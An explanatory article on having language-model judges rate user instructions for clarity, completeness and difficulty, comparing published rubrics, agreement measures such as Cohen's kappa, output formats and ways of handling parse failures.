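# Using language models to rate the quality and difficulty of user instructions

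## What it means for a model to rate an instruction

People who build tests for language models need instructions, meaning the requests users make of a model. Many take them from records of real use and have another language model, the judge, grade each one for quality or difficulty. The judge receives the instruction and a list of criteria, but no answer, and returns a label. For example, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the labels for the request "Who was the president of the US in 1975". The request meets four of the paper's seven criteria (specificity, domain knowledge, technical accuracy and relevance to the real world) but not complexity, problem-solving or creativity. The labels don't depend on the correct answer, Gerald Ford, or on whether any particular model would give it.

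Judges more commonly rate responses, the texts that a model produces when given an instruction. Li and colleagues use judges to rate both instructions and responses, and their two rating prompts (the texts that set out the judge's task and criteria) describe very different tasks. To rate an instruction, the judge assesses how well the request can test the capabilities of an advanced assistant. To rate responses, the judge receives the request and answers from two assistants, A and B, writes its own answer first, and then picks one of five verdicts, ranging from A's answer being much better to B's being much better.

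Rating an instruction is easily confused with rating a response, because both tasks use the same words. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), the judge scores the "clarity" of a response's language from 0 to 5, without access to the request. In *IF-CRITIC* (2025), the judge rates an instruction as low, medium or high quality according to how clearly and completely it conveys what the user wants. An unclear request can get a clear response, so neither score can substitute for the other. The *IF-CRITIC* prompt also includes a reminder that the judge need not answer the instruction, presumably because a model trained to carry out requests may otherwise do so.

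### Why builders do it

Real requests are plentiful, but most make poor test questions. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) used the model Llama-3-70B to label more than a million of the site's requests against the same seven criteria, while human voters still ranked the answers. "Hello" met none of the criteria, "what is cake" met one, and a request for a hydroponic nutrient recipe for lettuce, with exact amounts, met six. Greetings were so common that the team kept only 25 copies of each of the thousand or so most repeated requests, which removed 8.6% of the votes.

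The alternative, writing good questions by hand, is expensive. Li and colleagues report that GPQA, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions from domain experts, cost over $120,000 to curate. They estimate that labelling 200,000 Arena requests for BenchBuilder, their pipeline for turning logs into test sets, cost about $500 with GPT-4-Turbo and would cost about $45 with Llama-3-70B. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the GPQA budget paid for new questions with known answers, while the model only sorts requests that users have already typed. Sorting is still useful when so little of a log is usable. In a sample of 75,000 Arena requests labelled by GPT-3.5-Turbo, 95.4% met at least one of the seven criteria, 17.9% met six or more, and 0.2% met all seven.

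The practice has continued with newer models and stricter definitions. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, from November 2025, describes a label for expert-level requests. A model assigns the label based on the request alone, not the responses. About 5.5% of requests qualify, compared with about a third under the older criteria. LMArena expects these labels to be noisier and less strict than those of human experts.

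### Three ways of asking

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows an earlier survey in dividing judging into pointwise, pairwise and listwise forms. A pointwise judge grades one instruction at a time. The prompt grader in *The Art of Asking* (2025), for example, gives each instruction a quality grade from A to E and a difficulty rating of easy, medium or hard. A pairwise judge compares two instructions and picks, say, the harder one. A listwise judge scores or orders several instructions together.

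Pointwise rating scales better to large logs than pairwise comparison, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of instructions. A log of 200,000 instructions contains about 20 billion pairs, so a builder who wants comparisons has to sample them. But pointwise rating lacks a fixed point of comparison. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warned in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that absolute scores for responses are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Listwise rating supplies a comparison, but it depends on the other instructions in the batch, so an ordinary coding question may look hard among greetings.

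That 2023 paper also began the systematic study of model judges. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade chatbot responses, both in pairs and one at a time, and compared its judgments with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the experts themselves.

### Reliability, validity and bias

A rating is a measurement, and like any measurement it can be unreliable. Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel ratings of the same instruction agree. If a judge reads the 1975 question five times and calls it complex twice, its complexity label is unreliable, whichever label is correct. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) expresses reliability as a share of variance. A value of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in ratings reflects real differences in quality and 30% is measurement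 error. The paper uses 0.7 as the minimum acceptable reliability, a convention from psychological testing.

Validity is how far a rating tracks the property it is meant to measure. For scores to be valid, *LLJ Cards* (2026) requires that one can interpret them in relation to the concept as the researcher has defined it. A judge that rates clarity purely by length will give the same instruction the same score every time, but the score will measure length rather than clarity.

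In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn this into a two-part test. A valid judge keeps its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the property being judged, and changes it when a small edit does. Rewording the example as "In 1975, who was the US president?" should not change its clarity rating. Deleting "of the US" should lower the rating, since many countries had a president in 1975. Among judges that passed the stability part of the test, they found a score of 0.945 for stability and only 0.319 for responding to real changes. At least some of their data concerns responses, since it includes the human votes from MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced, but the logic of the test applies unchanged to instructions.

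Bias is error in a consistent direction. In *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes*, Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) studied 265 software developers' conversations with ChatGPT and scored the developers' prompts from 0 to 2 for context, giving full marks to prompts that both identified the code to change and supplied evidence such as an error message. The model they used as a judge systematically scored context lower than people did. Averaging ten runs of such a judge would give a steadier score that is still too low. For this reason, Chehbouni and colleagues connect random error with reliability and systematic error with validity.

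### Measuring agreement

Most evidence about judges is a measure of agreement, either between two sets of model ratings or between a model and people. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. But raters who label at random also agree some of the time, and they agree often when one label is common.

Take two judges who each sort 100 instructions into good and poor, with these results:

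| | Judge B: good | Judge B: poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: good | 73 | 7 | 80 |
| Judge A: poor | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 86 instructions. But each calls 80% of them good, so if they handed out labels at random at those rates, both would say good with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would say poor with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the part of the remaining room that the judges actually fill:

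κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each judge had called half the instructions good, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. The table also shows that judge B rejects only 13 of the 20 instructions that judge A calls poor. A builder who wants to remove poor instructions cares far more about those 20 than about the other 80.

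Published agreement figures also need correcting for chance. Zheng and colleagues report 85% agreement between GPT-4 and experts, but that figure leaves out ties, so two random judges would agree 50% of the time. With ties and inconsistent verdicts counted, agreement falls to 66%, against 33% for random judges. Corrected for chance, the two figures are roughly 0.70 and 0.49.

Accuracy can overstate how well a model labels instructions. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, DeepSeek-V3 labels requests as hard or not hard with 77% accuracy, but it identifies only about 60% of the requests that the reference labels mark as hard. The published figures imply that about 41% of the sample was hard, so always answering "not hard" would have been 59% accurate. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out to about 0.51.

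Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above, it also comes to 0.56. It is more useful for messier data, because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count a three-point gap on a scale as worse than a one-point gap. *TaxPraBen* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese tax work, used both alpha and Fleiss' kappa when people scored candidate prompts from 0 to 3. Fleiss' kappa is similar to Cohen's but handles more than two raters. After five rounds of cross-evaluation, average agreement on each set of prompts was between 0.8 and 1.

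Spearman correlation converts each rater's scores to ranks and measures how closely the ranks match, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. A constant bias in one rater's scores therefore doesn't change it. If one judge scores four instructions 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though the judges never give the same instruction the same score. This makes Spearman correlation useful to a builder who wants the hardest tenth of a log, but not to one who keeps everything rated 4 or above, because the second judge would pass two of these instructions and the first only one.

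The meaning of these numbers depends on who the other rater was. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight judges, counts accuracy, kappa and Spearman as measures of validity, which makes sense when the reference labels are sound. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo's instruction labels reached 85.6% agreement on 200 requests, but the reference was a majority vote of three other language models. LMArena's reference labels also came from four models, so such figures show agreement between models. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) notes that agreement across several judges raises confidence in a finding without proving any one judge valid. Human labels are a better reference, though Chehbouni and colleagues point out that these too are often collected with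 vague criteria.

### What carries over from studies of responses

In most published studies of judge models, including Zheng and colleagues', the models rated responses. Some of the findings probably hold for instructions, because the same models do both jobs and can misread criteria in both. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which judges used their own idea of a criterion instead of the definition they were given, and blended separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. This problem doesn't seem specific to responses, since a judge rating instructions could just as easily blend clarity and completeness.

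Other findings depend on features that instruction rating may lack. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, but order can't affect a judge that sees one instruction at a time. In September 2026, Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, reported that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. A judge rating users' instructions from a log has no writing of its own to favour, though it might if a model had generated the instructions.

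A model that rates an instruction does not see a response to it. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could misgrade answers to a maths problem it was able to solve, because the answers it was grading misled it. A model that rates only the instruction avoids this source of error, but it must estimate the difficulty of a task without seeing anyone attempt it.

Direct evidence has to come from studies where models rate something that resembles an instruction. One early study used software requirements, which are short statements of what a program must do. Baltes and colleagues describe how Lubos and co-workers asked Llama-2 whether each requirement had a given quality, yes or no, and compared its answers with those of human experts. Agreement was moderate for simple requirements and poor for complex ones.

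## Defining clarity, completeness and difficulty, and choosing a scale

The rating prompt has to name the property the judge should rate. The properties that matter most to someone choosing test questions are clarity, completeness and difficulty. An instruction is clear to the extent that it has one evident meaning, and complete to the extent that it supplies the information needed to carry it out. "Translate the attached letter into French" is clear but incomplete if the user forgot to attach the letter. "Make it better", sent with a full draft of an essay, is complete but unclear, because "better" could mean shorter, livelier or more formal.

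The third property, difficulty, can be rated or measured. Rated difficulty is how hard the judge thinks an instruction is, while measured difficulty is how often a specified group of people or models fails at it. The rubrics below all produce rated difficulty, and most combine it with something else.

### Seven yes/no criteria

In BenchBuilder, Li and colleagues have the judge consider seven yes/no questions about a request, explain each answer, and list the criteria the request meets. The score is the number of criteria listed. The table below paraphrases the questions and matches each to a property. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled 75,000 Chatbot Arena queries, and the last column gives the share it marked as meeting each criterion.

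| Criterion | What the judge decides | Property | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Does the request call for a well-defined output, with no ambiguity? | Clarity | 57.3% |
| Domain knowledge | Does it demand strong prior knowledge of a field? | Difficulty | 63.4% |
| Complexity | Does it have several components, variables or levels of depth? | Difficulty | 35.0% |
| Problem-solving | Must the assistant analyse a problem and devise a solution, beyond reciting facts or following fixed steps? | Difficulty | 34.9% |
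| Creativity | Does it need a creative approach or solution? | Difficulty, mostly of open-ended tasks | 26.1% |
| Technical accuracy | Must the answer be highly accurate and precise? | Difficulty | 39.0% |
| Real-world application | Does it relate to practical uses? | Relevance | 87.9% |

Only the specificity criterion concerns clarity. Most of the others concern difficulty, and none directly covers completeness. The total therefore mixes properties, and a vague but hard request can score as high as a clear but easier one. Li and colleagues call this total a "quality score" in the BenchBuilder paper but a "hardness score" in their post on hard prompts. The post also words the criteria more briefly. It defines specificity only as asking for a specific output and doesn't mention ambiguity, which weakens the one criterion about clarity.

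The paper's example question about the 1975 president scores four because it meets one criterion for clarity, two for difficulty and one for relevance. It counts as needing domain knowledge, although the criterion's full wording is about mastery of a field's concepts, which recalling one president hardly requires.

A physics problem meets six. In it, a 50,000 kg airplane flying at 60 m/s accelerates at 5 m/s² over 600 metres, and the user wants its final speed and the net force. The two extra criteria are complexity and problem-solving. But the solution takes only two school formulas:

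v = √(60² + 2 × 5 × 600) ≈ 98 m/s

F = 50,000 × 5 = 250,000 newtons

Six is also close to the highest score a technical request can get, since almost no query met all seven criteria. A research problem in aerodynamics would probably fall in the same group as this exercise, because the score counts the kinds of demand a request makes without measuring how severe each one is.

Requests that meet six of the seven criteria usually lack creativity. The post on hard prompts gives four examples, on lettuce nutrients, an integral, graphics code and an email server, and creativity is the missing criterion in each. A request for the opening of a short story about a man with an iPhone in the 1930s meets only three criteria: specificity, creativity and real-world application. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favour technical requests. A builder who wants hard writing tasks would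 need a different rubric, or at least a different way of combining these criteria into a score.

Real-world application has the opposite problem, because 87.9% of queries meet it, including the president question and a request for ten sentences ending in the word "apple". Two queries picked at random therefore differ on it only 21% of the time (2 × 0.879 × 0.121), compared with 49% for specificity, which 57.3% meet. The average query meets about 3.4 criteria, and real-world application contributes about 0.88 of that. Dropping it would lower most totals by one and leave their order much the same.

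### Five labels, with and without definitions

A builder can avoid a mixed total by asking for separate ratings. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3 models write four million user requests, then had the smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rate each one for quality and for difficulty. Both scales have five labels, but the two prompts treat them very differently.

The quality prompt defines every label, from "very poor" to "excellent", in terms of clarity, specificity and coherence, but the definitions also include completeness. A "poor" request is somewhat unclear or lacks important details. A "good" one gives enough context for the judge to understand what the user wants, while an "excellent" one contains "all the necessary information and context for providing a comprehensive response". As the labels rise, the standard shifts from whether one can understand the request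 to whether one can carry it out. The request to translate a missing letter has no obvious place on this scale, because it is easy to understand but impossible to carry out.

The difficulty prompt does not define its labels, which range from "very easy" to "very hard". Before choosing one, the judge writes down what the user wants and what "the models need to know". In an appendix, Xu and colleagues define difficulty as the level of knowledge the task requires. The prompt leaves out that definition, but it does have the judge consider what knowledge is needed.

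Rating quality and difficulty separately revealed changes that a single total could have hidden. When Xu and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, the average quality of the generated requests fell slightly and their average difficulty rose. But we can't tell from the ratings whether the requests became harder or the judge mistook muddled requests for hard ones.

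Xu and colleagues computed those averages by converting the labels to numbers from 1 to 5. This assumes that the step from "easy" to "medium" is as large as the step from "hard" to "very hard", but nothing in the prompt ensures that. Reporting the share of requests at each level avoids the assumption.

When labels are undefined, each judge has to decide where "medium" ends and "hard" begins. A second judge, Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, rated one of the Magpie datasets as both harder and better than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had. The difficulty ratings shifted as expected, since those labels were undefined. The quality ratings shifted even though their labels were defined, perhaps because phrases such as "somewhat unclear" and "moderately clear" are almost as open to interpretation as the bare labels.

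Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training*, used a very similar difficulty prompt but added a one-line definition of each level:

- **Very easy:** a basic question that needs minimal reasoning.
- **Easy:** a simple factual query with slightly more depth.
- **Medium:** moderate reasoning, explanation or several steps.
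- **Hard:** advanced concepts, deeper analysis or several interrelated steps.
- **Very hard:** expert-level work that needs significant domain expertise, synthesis or novel problem-solving.

These definitions give the judge something to match a request against, but the lower levels are mostly about reasoning, while the top level brings in expertise. For example, a request for the name of a small country's deputy finance minister in 1975 fits "easy" because it is a simple factual query, although very few people could answer it from memory. A judge that rates difficulty by the knowledge required, as in Magpie, might well label it "hard".

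The definitions also put most of the data in the medium level. The finished dataset is 51.8% medium, 25.7% hard, 11.2% easy, 6.5% very hard and 4.7% very easy, even though Zhao and colleagues had deliberately reduced the number of easy and medium entries. Two entries picked at random share a label about 35% of the time, compared with 20% if the five levels were the same size. The labels are enough to discard easy problems, which is what Zhao and colleagues wanted, but they can't be used to choose among the hundreds of thousands of medium ones.

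### Ten points

A scale with more points may allow finer distinctions. In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) generated 30,000 instructions meant to require expert knowledge and had GPT-4o rate their difficulty from 1 to 10. They asked the model to weigh the task's complexity, the domain knowledge it requires, the mental effort of understanding it, and its technical depth.

The guidelines, however, describe the scores in pairs: 1–2 for elementary knowledge, 3–4 for some specialised knowledge, 5–6 for solid expertise in a field, 7–8 for deep expert knowledge, and 9–10 for research-level expertise. With only five descriptions for ten numbers, nothing in the prompt distinguishes a 7 from an 8. The extra numbers may affect repeatability, but their meaning comes from the judge rather than the rubric. The descriptions also mention only knowledge and expertise, although the judge is supposed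 to weigh four factors. A long logic puzzle that requires no special knowledge scores high on mental effort but low on both knowledge and expertise.

On this scale the PiKa instructions average 7.39, and those in the larger Magpie dataset average 2.65. The gap is wide enough that small differences between neighbouring scores hardly matter. It's less clear that a score of 7.39 indicates a need for deep specialised knowledge, as the rubric defines it. One of the two instructions that Yin and colleagues present as representative asks for the common causes of eye twitching, along with relaxation techniques, dietary adjustments, medical treatments and the rare cases that call for surgery. It has many parts, but a good general health website would cover most of them.

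Yin and colleagues rate realism separately, also from 1 to 10, by asking whether the task is feasible, practical and free of contradictions. PiKa averages 8.98 and Magpie 8.77. Like BenchBuilder's real-world criterion, realism barely separates the two sets, but because it has its own scale, it doesn't dilute the difficulty score. PiKa also has a quality scale, but the judge rates each instruction together with its response, so the score can't be used to measure the instruction's clarity or completeness.

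### Comparing versions and counting tags

All of these rubrics are pointwise. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, call this direct scoring, and found that ChatGPT, used this way, gave most instructions similar and rather high scores. Their alternative, part of a method called Deita, forces the scores apart in three steps:

1. ChatGPT takes each of 2,000 instructions and rewrites it five times in succession. Each rewrite should make it more complex, for instance by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning.
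2. ChatGPT sees all six versions in one prompt, ranks them and scores them from 1 to 5, with a 6 for any question that is "too complex for you to answer".
3. A smaller model, LLaMA-1 7B, learns to predict these scores from the instruction alone, so that it can rate large collections cheaply.

One example begins as a request for a birthday wish for someone who loves animals. Four versions of increasing complexity got 8, 8, 7 and 8 when scored directly on a 1 to 10 scale, but 1, 2, 4 and 6 when scored side by side.

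The second set of scores is more spread out but not obviously more accurate. The third version differs from the second mainly in vocabulary, with dogs, cats and birds becoming canines, felines and avians, yet its score rises from 2 to 4. The last version does add a real demand, for personal memories and details about the animals. But it got a 6, the score reserved for questions too complex for ChatGPT to answer, and ChatGPT can write a birthday greeting. The judge seems to have given the 6 to the most complex version in the batch, regardless of how the score was defined. Listwise scores also depend on the batch, so a simple version of a calculus problem may get a 1 while the ornate birthday wish gets a 6.

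Liu and colleagues tested the method by selecting the 6,000 highest-scoring examples from a collection, training a model on them, and measuring the model on MT-Bench. With 50,000 examples to choose from, side-by-side scoring beat direct scoring by 5.73 to 5.16 in the stronger of two collections and by 5.29 to 4.87 in the weaker one. Direct scoring did worse than picking examples at random, which gave 5.84 and 4.93. In the stronger collection, side-by-side scoring also fell slightly short of random choice until it could draw on the full 300,000 examples, where it reached 6.27. The test measures how useful the selected examples are for training, so it doesn't show that the scores match how hard the instructions are.

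Difficulty can also be estimated without asking a model for a score. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT label each request with short tags for the user's intentions, such as "information retrieval" or "for loop", without giving it a fixed list. They dropped rare tags and merged duplicates, which left about 6,600. They measured a request's complexity by its number of tags, which averaged 4.48 in a pool of 306,044 conversations.

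The method's advantage is that anyone can inspect the tags behind a score. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 check a sample of 2,000 tagged requests, and it judged that 96.1% had no wrong tags. This check doesn't cover missing tags, which also affect the count. They suspect that ChatGPT overlooked some tags and that their clean-up removed others. When they trained models on sets of requests averaging from 6.7 to 16.6 tags per request, performance rose overall with the number of tags, but small differences in the count had no clear effect. A request with five tags is therefore not reliably more complex than one with four.

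Tags also measure breadth better than depth. A request to plan a trip, estimate its cost and write a packing list has at least three intentions, while a request to prove a famous theorem has perhaps two, mathematics and proof. Other counts of a request's parts have the same limitation. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) describes a measure built from eight features of an instruction's length, content and format. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT turn each instruction into a tree of meanings and count its nodes, which also did worse than random selection. Tag counts are still used. *TAG-INSTRUCT* (2025), a method for making instructions more complex, measures its progress with the tagging model from InsTag.

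### Whose difficulty, and in what unit

An instruction's difficulty depends on who is trying to follow it, and measuring that difficulty requires a unit. The methods described so far differ in whose difficulty they rate and in the unit they use, and several leave one of the two unstated.

| Method | Hard for whom | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Advanced AI assistants | Number of criteria met |
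| Xu and colleagues | "The models", unnamed | Knowledge required |
| Zhao and colleagues | Not stated | Reasoning and steps, with expertise at the top |
| Yin and colleagues | Not stated | Mostly knowledge |
| Liu and colleagues | The judge, for the top score | Place among rewritten versions |
| Lu and colleagues | Not stated | Number of intentions |

The same instruction can be rated easy or hard depending on how difficulty is defined and who is assumed to be answering. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by hand requires only primary-school knowledge, but it takes hundreds of small steps and perhaps half an hour, so it's very easy if difficulty means the knowledge required and hard if it means steps or time. For a model that can run code, it's trivial. A question about how two common medicines interact takes few steps but requires specialist knowledge, so a pharmacist can answer it in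 seconds while a typical person may have no idea.

Whose difficulty to rate depends on what the evaluation set is for. If the aim is to compare current models, the ratings should reflect difficulty for those models, but such ratings go out of date. A request that challenged an "advanced AI assistant" in 2024 may be routine for one in 2026. Difficulty for a typical person or a named kind of expert changes more slowly, so it is better for tracking progress over several years. But people and models find different things hard, so a set that is hard for experts may not reveal any differences between models.

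A judge can estimate difficulty in steps or required knowledge by reading the request, but these estimates are hard to check because people can divide the same solution into four steps or fourteen. Time and failure rate are easier to check because someone can attempt the task and record the result. None of the six methods uses either, although the top score in Deita comes close to a prediction of failure.

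A builder could ask the judge to predict how many out of 100 practising accountants, each with internet access and one hour, would fail to give a correct answer. This wording specifies the people, their tools, the time limit and the unit. It also makes the rating a prediction that the builder can test against measured difficulty on a sample.

The difficulty of an instruction depends on what counts as a correct response. A request for a birthday greeting is easy if any greeting will do, but very hard if it has to be one that a stranger would remember. For open-ended requests, the rating prompt has to state the standard a response must meet, or judges will apply different standards.

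### One request under three rubrics

Suppose a user writes: "Our database has been slow since we moved it to the new server. Fix it so that it can handle ten times as many users." The request doesn't include the type of database, the slow queries, the server's specifications or the current number of users. The table compares this request with a version that adds all of these details and a target response time, and with a shortened airplane problem that asks only for the final speed. The ratings are illustrative and come from applying the rubrics by hand, so a model might differ by a level on some of them.

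| Request | BenchBuilder criteria | Magpie quality | Magpie difficulty | PiKa difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, as written | 5 of 7 | Poor | Hard | 7 |
| Database, with details | 6 of 7 | Excellent | Hard | 7 |
| Airplane, final speed only | 5 of 7 | Excellent | Easy | 3 |

BenchBuilder gives five to both the original database request, which lacks specificity and creativity, and the short airplane problem, which lacks complexity and creativity. Its score therefore doesn't distinguish a vague job for a specialist from a precise exercise for a school student. The PiKa scale places these two far apart, but it rates the two database requests the same because it doesn't account for missing information. Only the pair of Magpie ratings separates all three instructions.

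Even with that pair, the builder can't tell whether a "poor" request has several possible meanings or lacks information. A builder can repair a request that lacks information by adding realistic details. If the meaning is unclear, the builder has to guess what the user wanted, and may do better to discard the request. Separate ratings for clarity and completeness would show which problem it is. The database request would score fairly well on clarity and badly on completeness.

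Missing information also makes the difficulty rating doubtful. The database may be slow because it lacks one index, a lookup table that an administrator can add in minutes, or because the whole design can't cope with more users. The judge has to assume one of these causes and rate how hard it is to fix. The rating prompt can include an instruction to assume that the user will supply any missing details, or it can allow "cannot tell" as an answer.

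The gap matters again when models answer the request. Li and colleagues use a judging prompt under which a clarifying question counts as more helpful than an answer based on assumptions when a request is ambiguous. A model could therefore do well on the original database request by asking for the query logs, without showing that it can repair a database.

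## In-context examples and output format in the rating prompt

In addition to a rubric that defines what to rate, the rating prompt has to specify what the judge writes and in what order. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Anything the judge writes before the label can therefore influence it, while an explanation written afterward can only justify a label already chosen.

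### Writing the analysis before the label

Magpie's difficulty prompt puts the analysis first. Xu and colleagues have the judge fill in a small JSON object, a set of named fields that a program can read. The table lists the object's three fields in order, with example answers for the request to fix a slow database.

| Field | Text supplied in the prompt | What the judge might add |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | "The user wants to" | make a slow database handle ten times as many users |
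| Knowledge | "To solve this problem, the models need to know" | how to find slow queries, add indexes and size a server |
| Difficulty | Five labels, from "very easy" to "very hard" | hard |

The intent field lets anyone checking the ratings quickly see whether the judge understood the request. It also commits the judge to one reading, because the supplied opening leaves room for only one goal, so a fluent intent field doesn't show that the instruction was clear. For example, given "Make it better" and a draft essay, the judge might write that the user wants a more formal essay, and then rate how hard it is to make an essay more formal.

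The knowledge field makes the rating depend more on what someone has to know, and there is no matching field for the number of steps. In the knowledge field, the judge also guesses whether the slow database needs one index or a whole new design, and that guess affects the label. The judge therefore picks the label according to P(label | instruction, intent, knowledge), where the bar means "given", rather than P(label | instruction). The analysis should improve the label if it is good and worsen it if the guess is wrong.

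Zhao and colleagues use nearly the same directions, including the analysis of intent and knowledge, but their output format has only the difficulty field and forbids further explanation. The judge therefore has nowhere to write the analysis, unless it is a reasoning model that works through the task before answering. Dropping two sentences of perhaps 25 tokens each from 1.4 million ratings saves about 70 million tokens, but it also leaves no record to help a person understand a strange label.

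Li and colleagues also put the explanation first in BenchBuilder, followed by a list of numbers for the criteria the request meets. If the judge writes that a request needs domain knowledge but leaves that number out of the list, the program records a "no" and can't detect the error. An empty list is also valid, since "hello" meets none of the criteria, so the program has to distinguish it from a missing list. Seven separate yes/no fields would take more tokens but would make any omission obvious.

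### Whether a fixed format harms reasoning

A 2024 paper by Zhi Rui Tam and co-workers, *Let Me Speak Freely?*, raised the possibility that the output format itself can make a model's answers worse. It compared models' free-text answers with their answers in formats such as JSON, using reasoning problems such as school maths and joining the last letters of several names. The models reasoned worse in the fixed formats, and generally worse still when the format was stricter. On classification tasks, where a model picks from a set of labels, JSON often did no harm and sometimes helped.

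Part of the drop in performance came from the order of the JSON fields. On the last-letter problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before it reasoned.

Will Kurt of .txt, a company that makes structured-output software, argued in a reply called *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair because Tam's team had used different prompts for the free and structured conditions. With matching prompts and room to reason in both conditions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did slightly better with structure on all three reasoning tasks that Kurt reran. The company has an obvious interest in this result, but Kurt's explanation is plausible and fits what Tam's team saw with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

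The risk depends on whether any fixed format does harm or mainly those that keep the model from reasoning before it answers. If it is mainly those, Magpie's three fields should be fairly safe, and a lone difficulty field is riskier. Rating an instruction ends in a classification, the kind of task where Tam's team found the least harm, but a good label may depend on reasoning about what the task involves. Both experiments had models solve problems rather than rate them, and the models are now old.

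*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared nine ways of prompting four open-weight judges across 27 languages. The judges rated translations, summaries, answers and maths solutions, not instructions. In the basic prompt, the judge gives its scores and then briefly justifies them. In the chain-of-thought prompt, it reasons step by step before giving the overall score.

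On summaries, scores varied less across languages when the model reasoned before scoring. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.021 with chain-of-thought and 0.031 with the basic prompt. The gap was much larger across all tasks, at 0.036 and 0.135, but mostly because Mehrabi and colleagues did not use chain-of-thought for translation, the task on which scores varied most.

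The study tests the effect of when the judge reasons. It doesn't test whether JSON harms the reasoning, because every judge had to follow a response format. A builder can test this by running the judge twice on a sample with human labels, once filling in the JSON and once writing its analysis and rating freely, with a second call to convert the result to JSON. If the free-form ratings agree no better with the human labels, the extra call isn't worth paying for.

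### When a program cannot read the rating

A judge can choose the right label and still produce a parse failure, which is output that a program cannot extract a valid rating from. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), which used Magpie's prompts to label two large training datasets, gives some typical cases. Instead of "Information seeking", the judge might return the label in capitals, in angle brackets or as a list with one item. The angle brackets probably came from the prompt, which uses them to mark the blanks. Magpie's difficulty prompt marks its blanks with square brackets, so "[hard]" is a predictable error.

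Other failures come from errors in the JSON around the label, such as an unbalanced quotation mark, a missing comma, or a sentence before the opening brace. Free-text fields may improve the label, but they also make these failures more likely. For example, if the judge copies a LaTeX formula into the intent field, the formula's backslashes may make the JSON invalid because JSON reserves the backslash for escaping special characters.

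The judge may also carry out the instruction instead of rating it. Given "Write a limerick about tax returns", the judge may return a limerick, which the program rejects. The error is harder to spot when the instruction is itself a rating task. If a user wants an exam question labelled from "very easy" to "very hard" in JSON, the judge may rate the exam question, and the program will accept the result as a rating of the user's request.

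Magpie's prompt reduces this risk by putting the instruction under its own heading, inside quotation marks, and placing the output format last. Quotation marks fail when the instruction contains the same marks, as Python code often does, so it's safer to choose a marker that doesn't occur in the instruction. A reminder not to answer the instruction, like the one in *IF-CRITIC*, adds only a sentence to the prompt. The intent field helps too, because if it contains a limerick instead of a description, the model has clearly answered the instruction.

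Builders have three main remedies for parse failures, and each can introduce errors of its own.

**Tolerant parsing** repairs the output after the judge has written it. The parser in *Fixing It in Post* removes code formatting and any text outside the outermost braces, keeps only the first JSON block, and repairs quotation marks, commas and backslashes. If the output still fails, the program logs it and resets only the affected fields, so one bad output doesn't ruin a whole batch. However, a repair can recover the wrong rating. If a judge writes a block with "medium" and then a corrected block with "hard", a parser that keeps the first block records "medium". A simpler parser that searches the text for "hard" will also match "very hard".

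**Strict matching with retries** accepts only the exact labels and asks again after anything else. Retries tend to fail on the same instructions, because an awkward instruction often causes the same problem each time. If each attempt failed 10% of the time, three attempts would leave only 0.1% of instructions unrated if failures were independent, but at least 2% if that share of instructions always produced an invalid label. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, an identical retry will mostly repeat the error. The builder has to raise the temperature or describe the error in the new prompt, so the awkward instructions are rated under different conditions from the rest.

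**Constrained decoding** prevents invalid output by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the format. In the difficulty field, for example, the judge can write only one of the five labels. The output always parses unless it reaches the length limit before it is complete.

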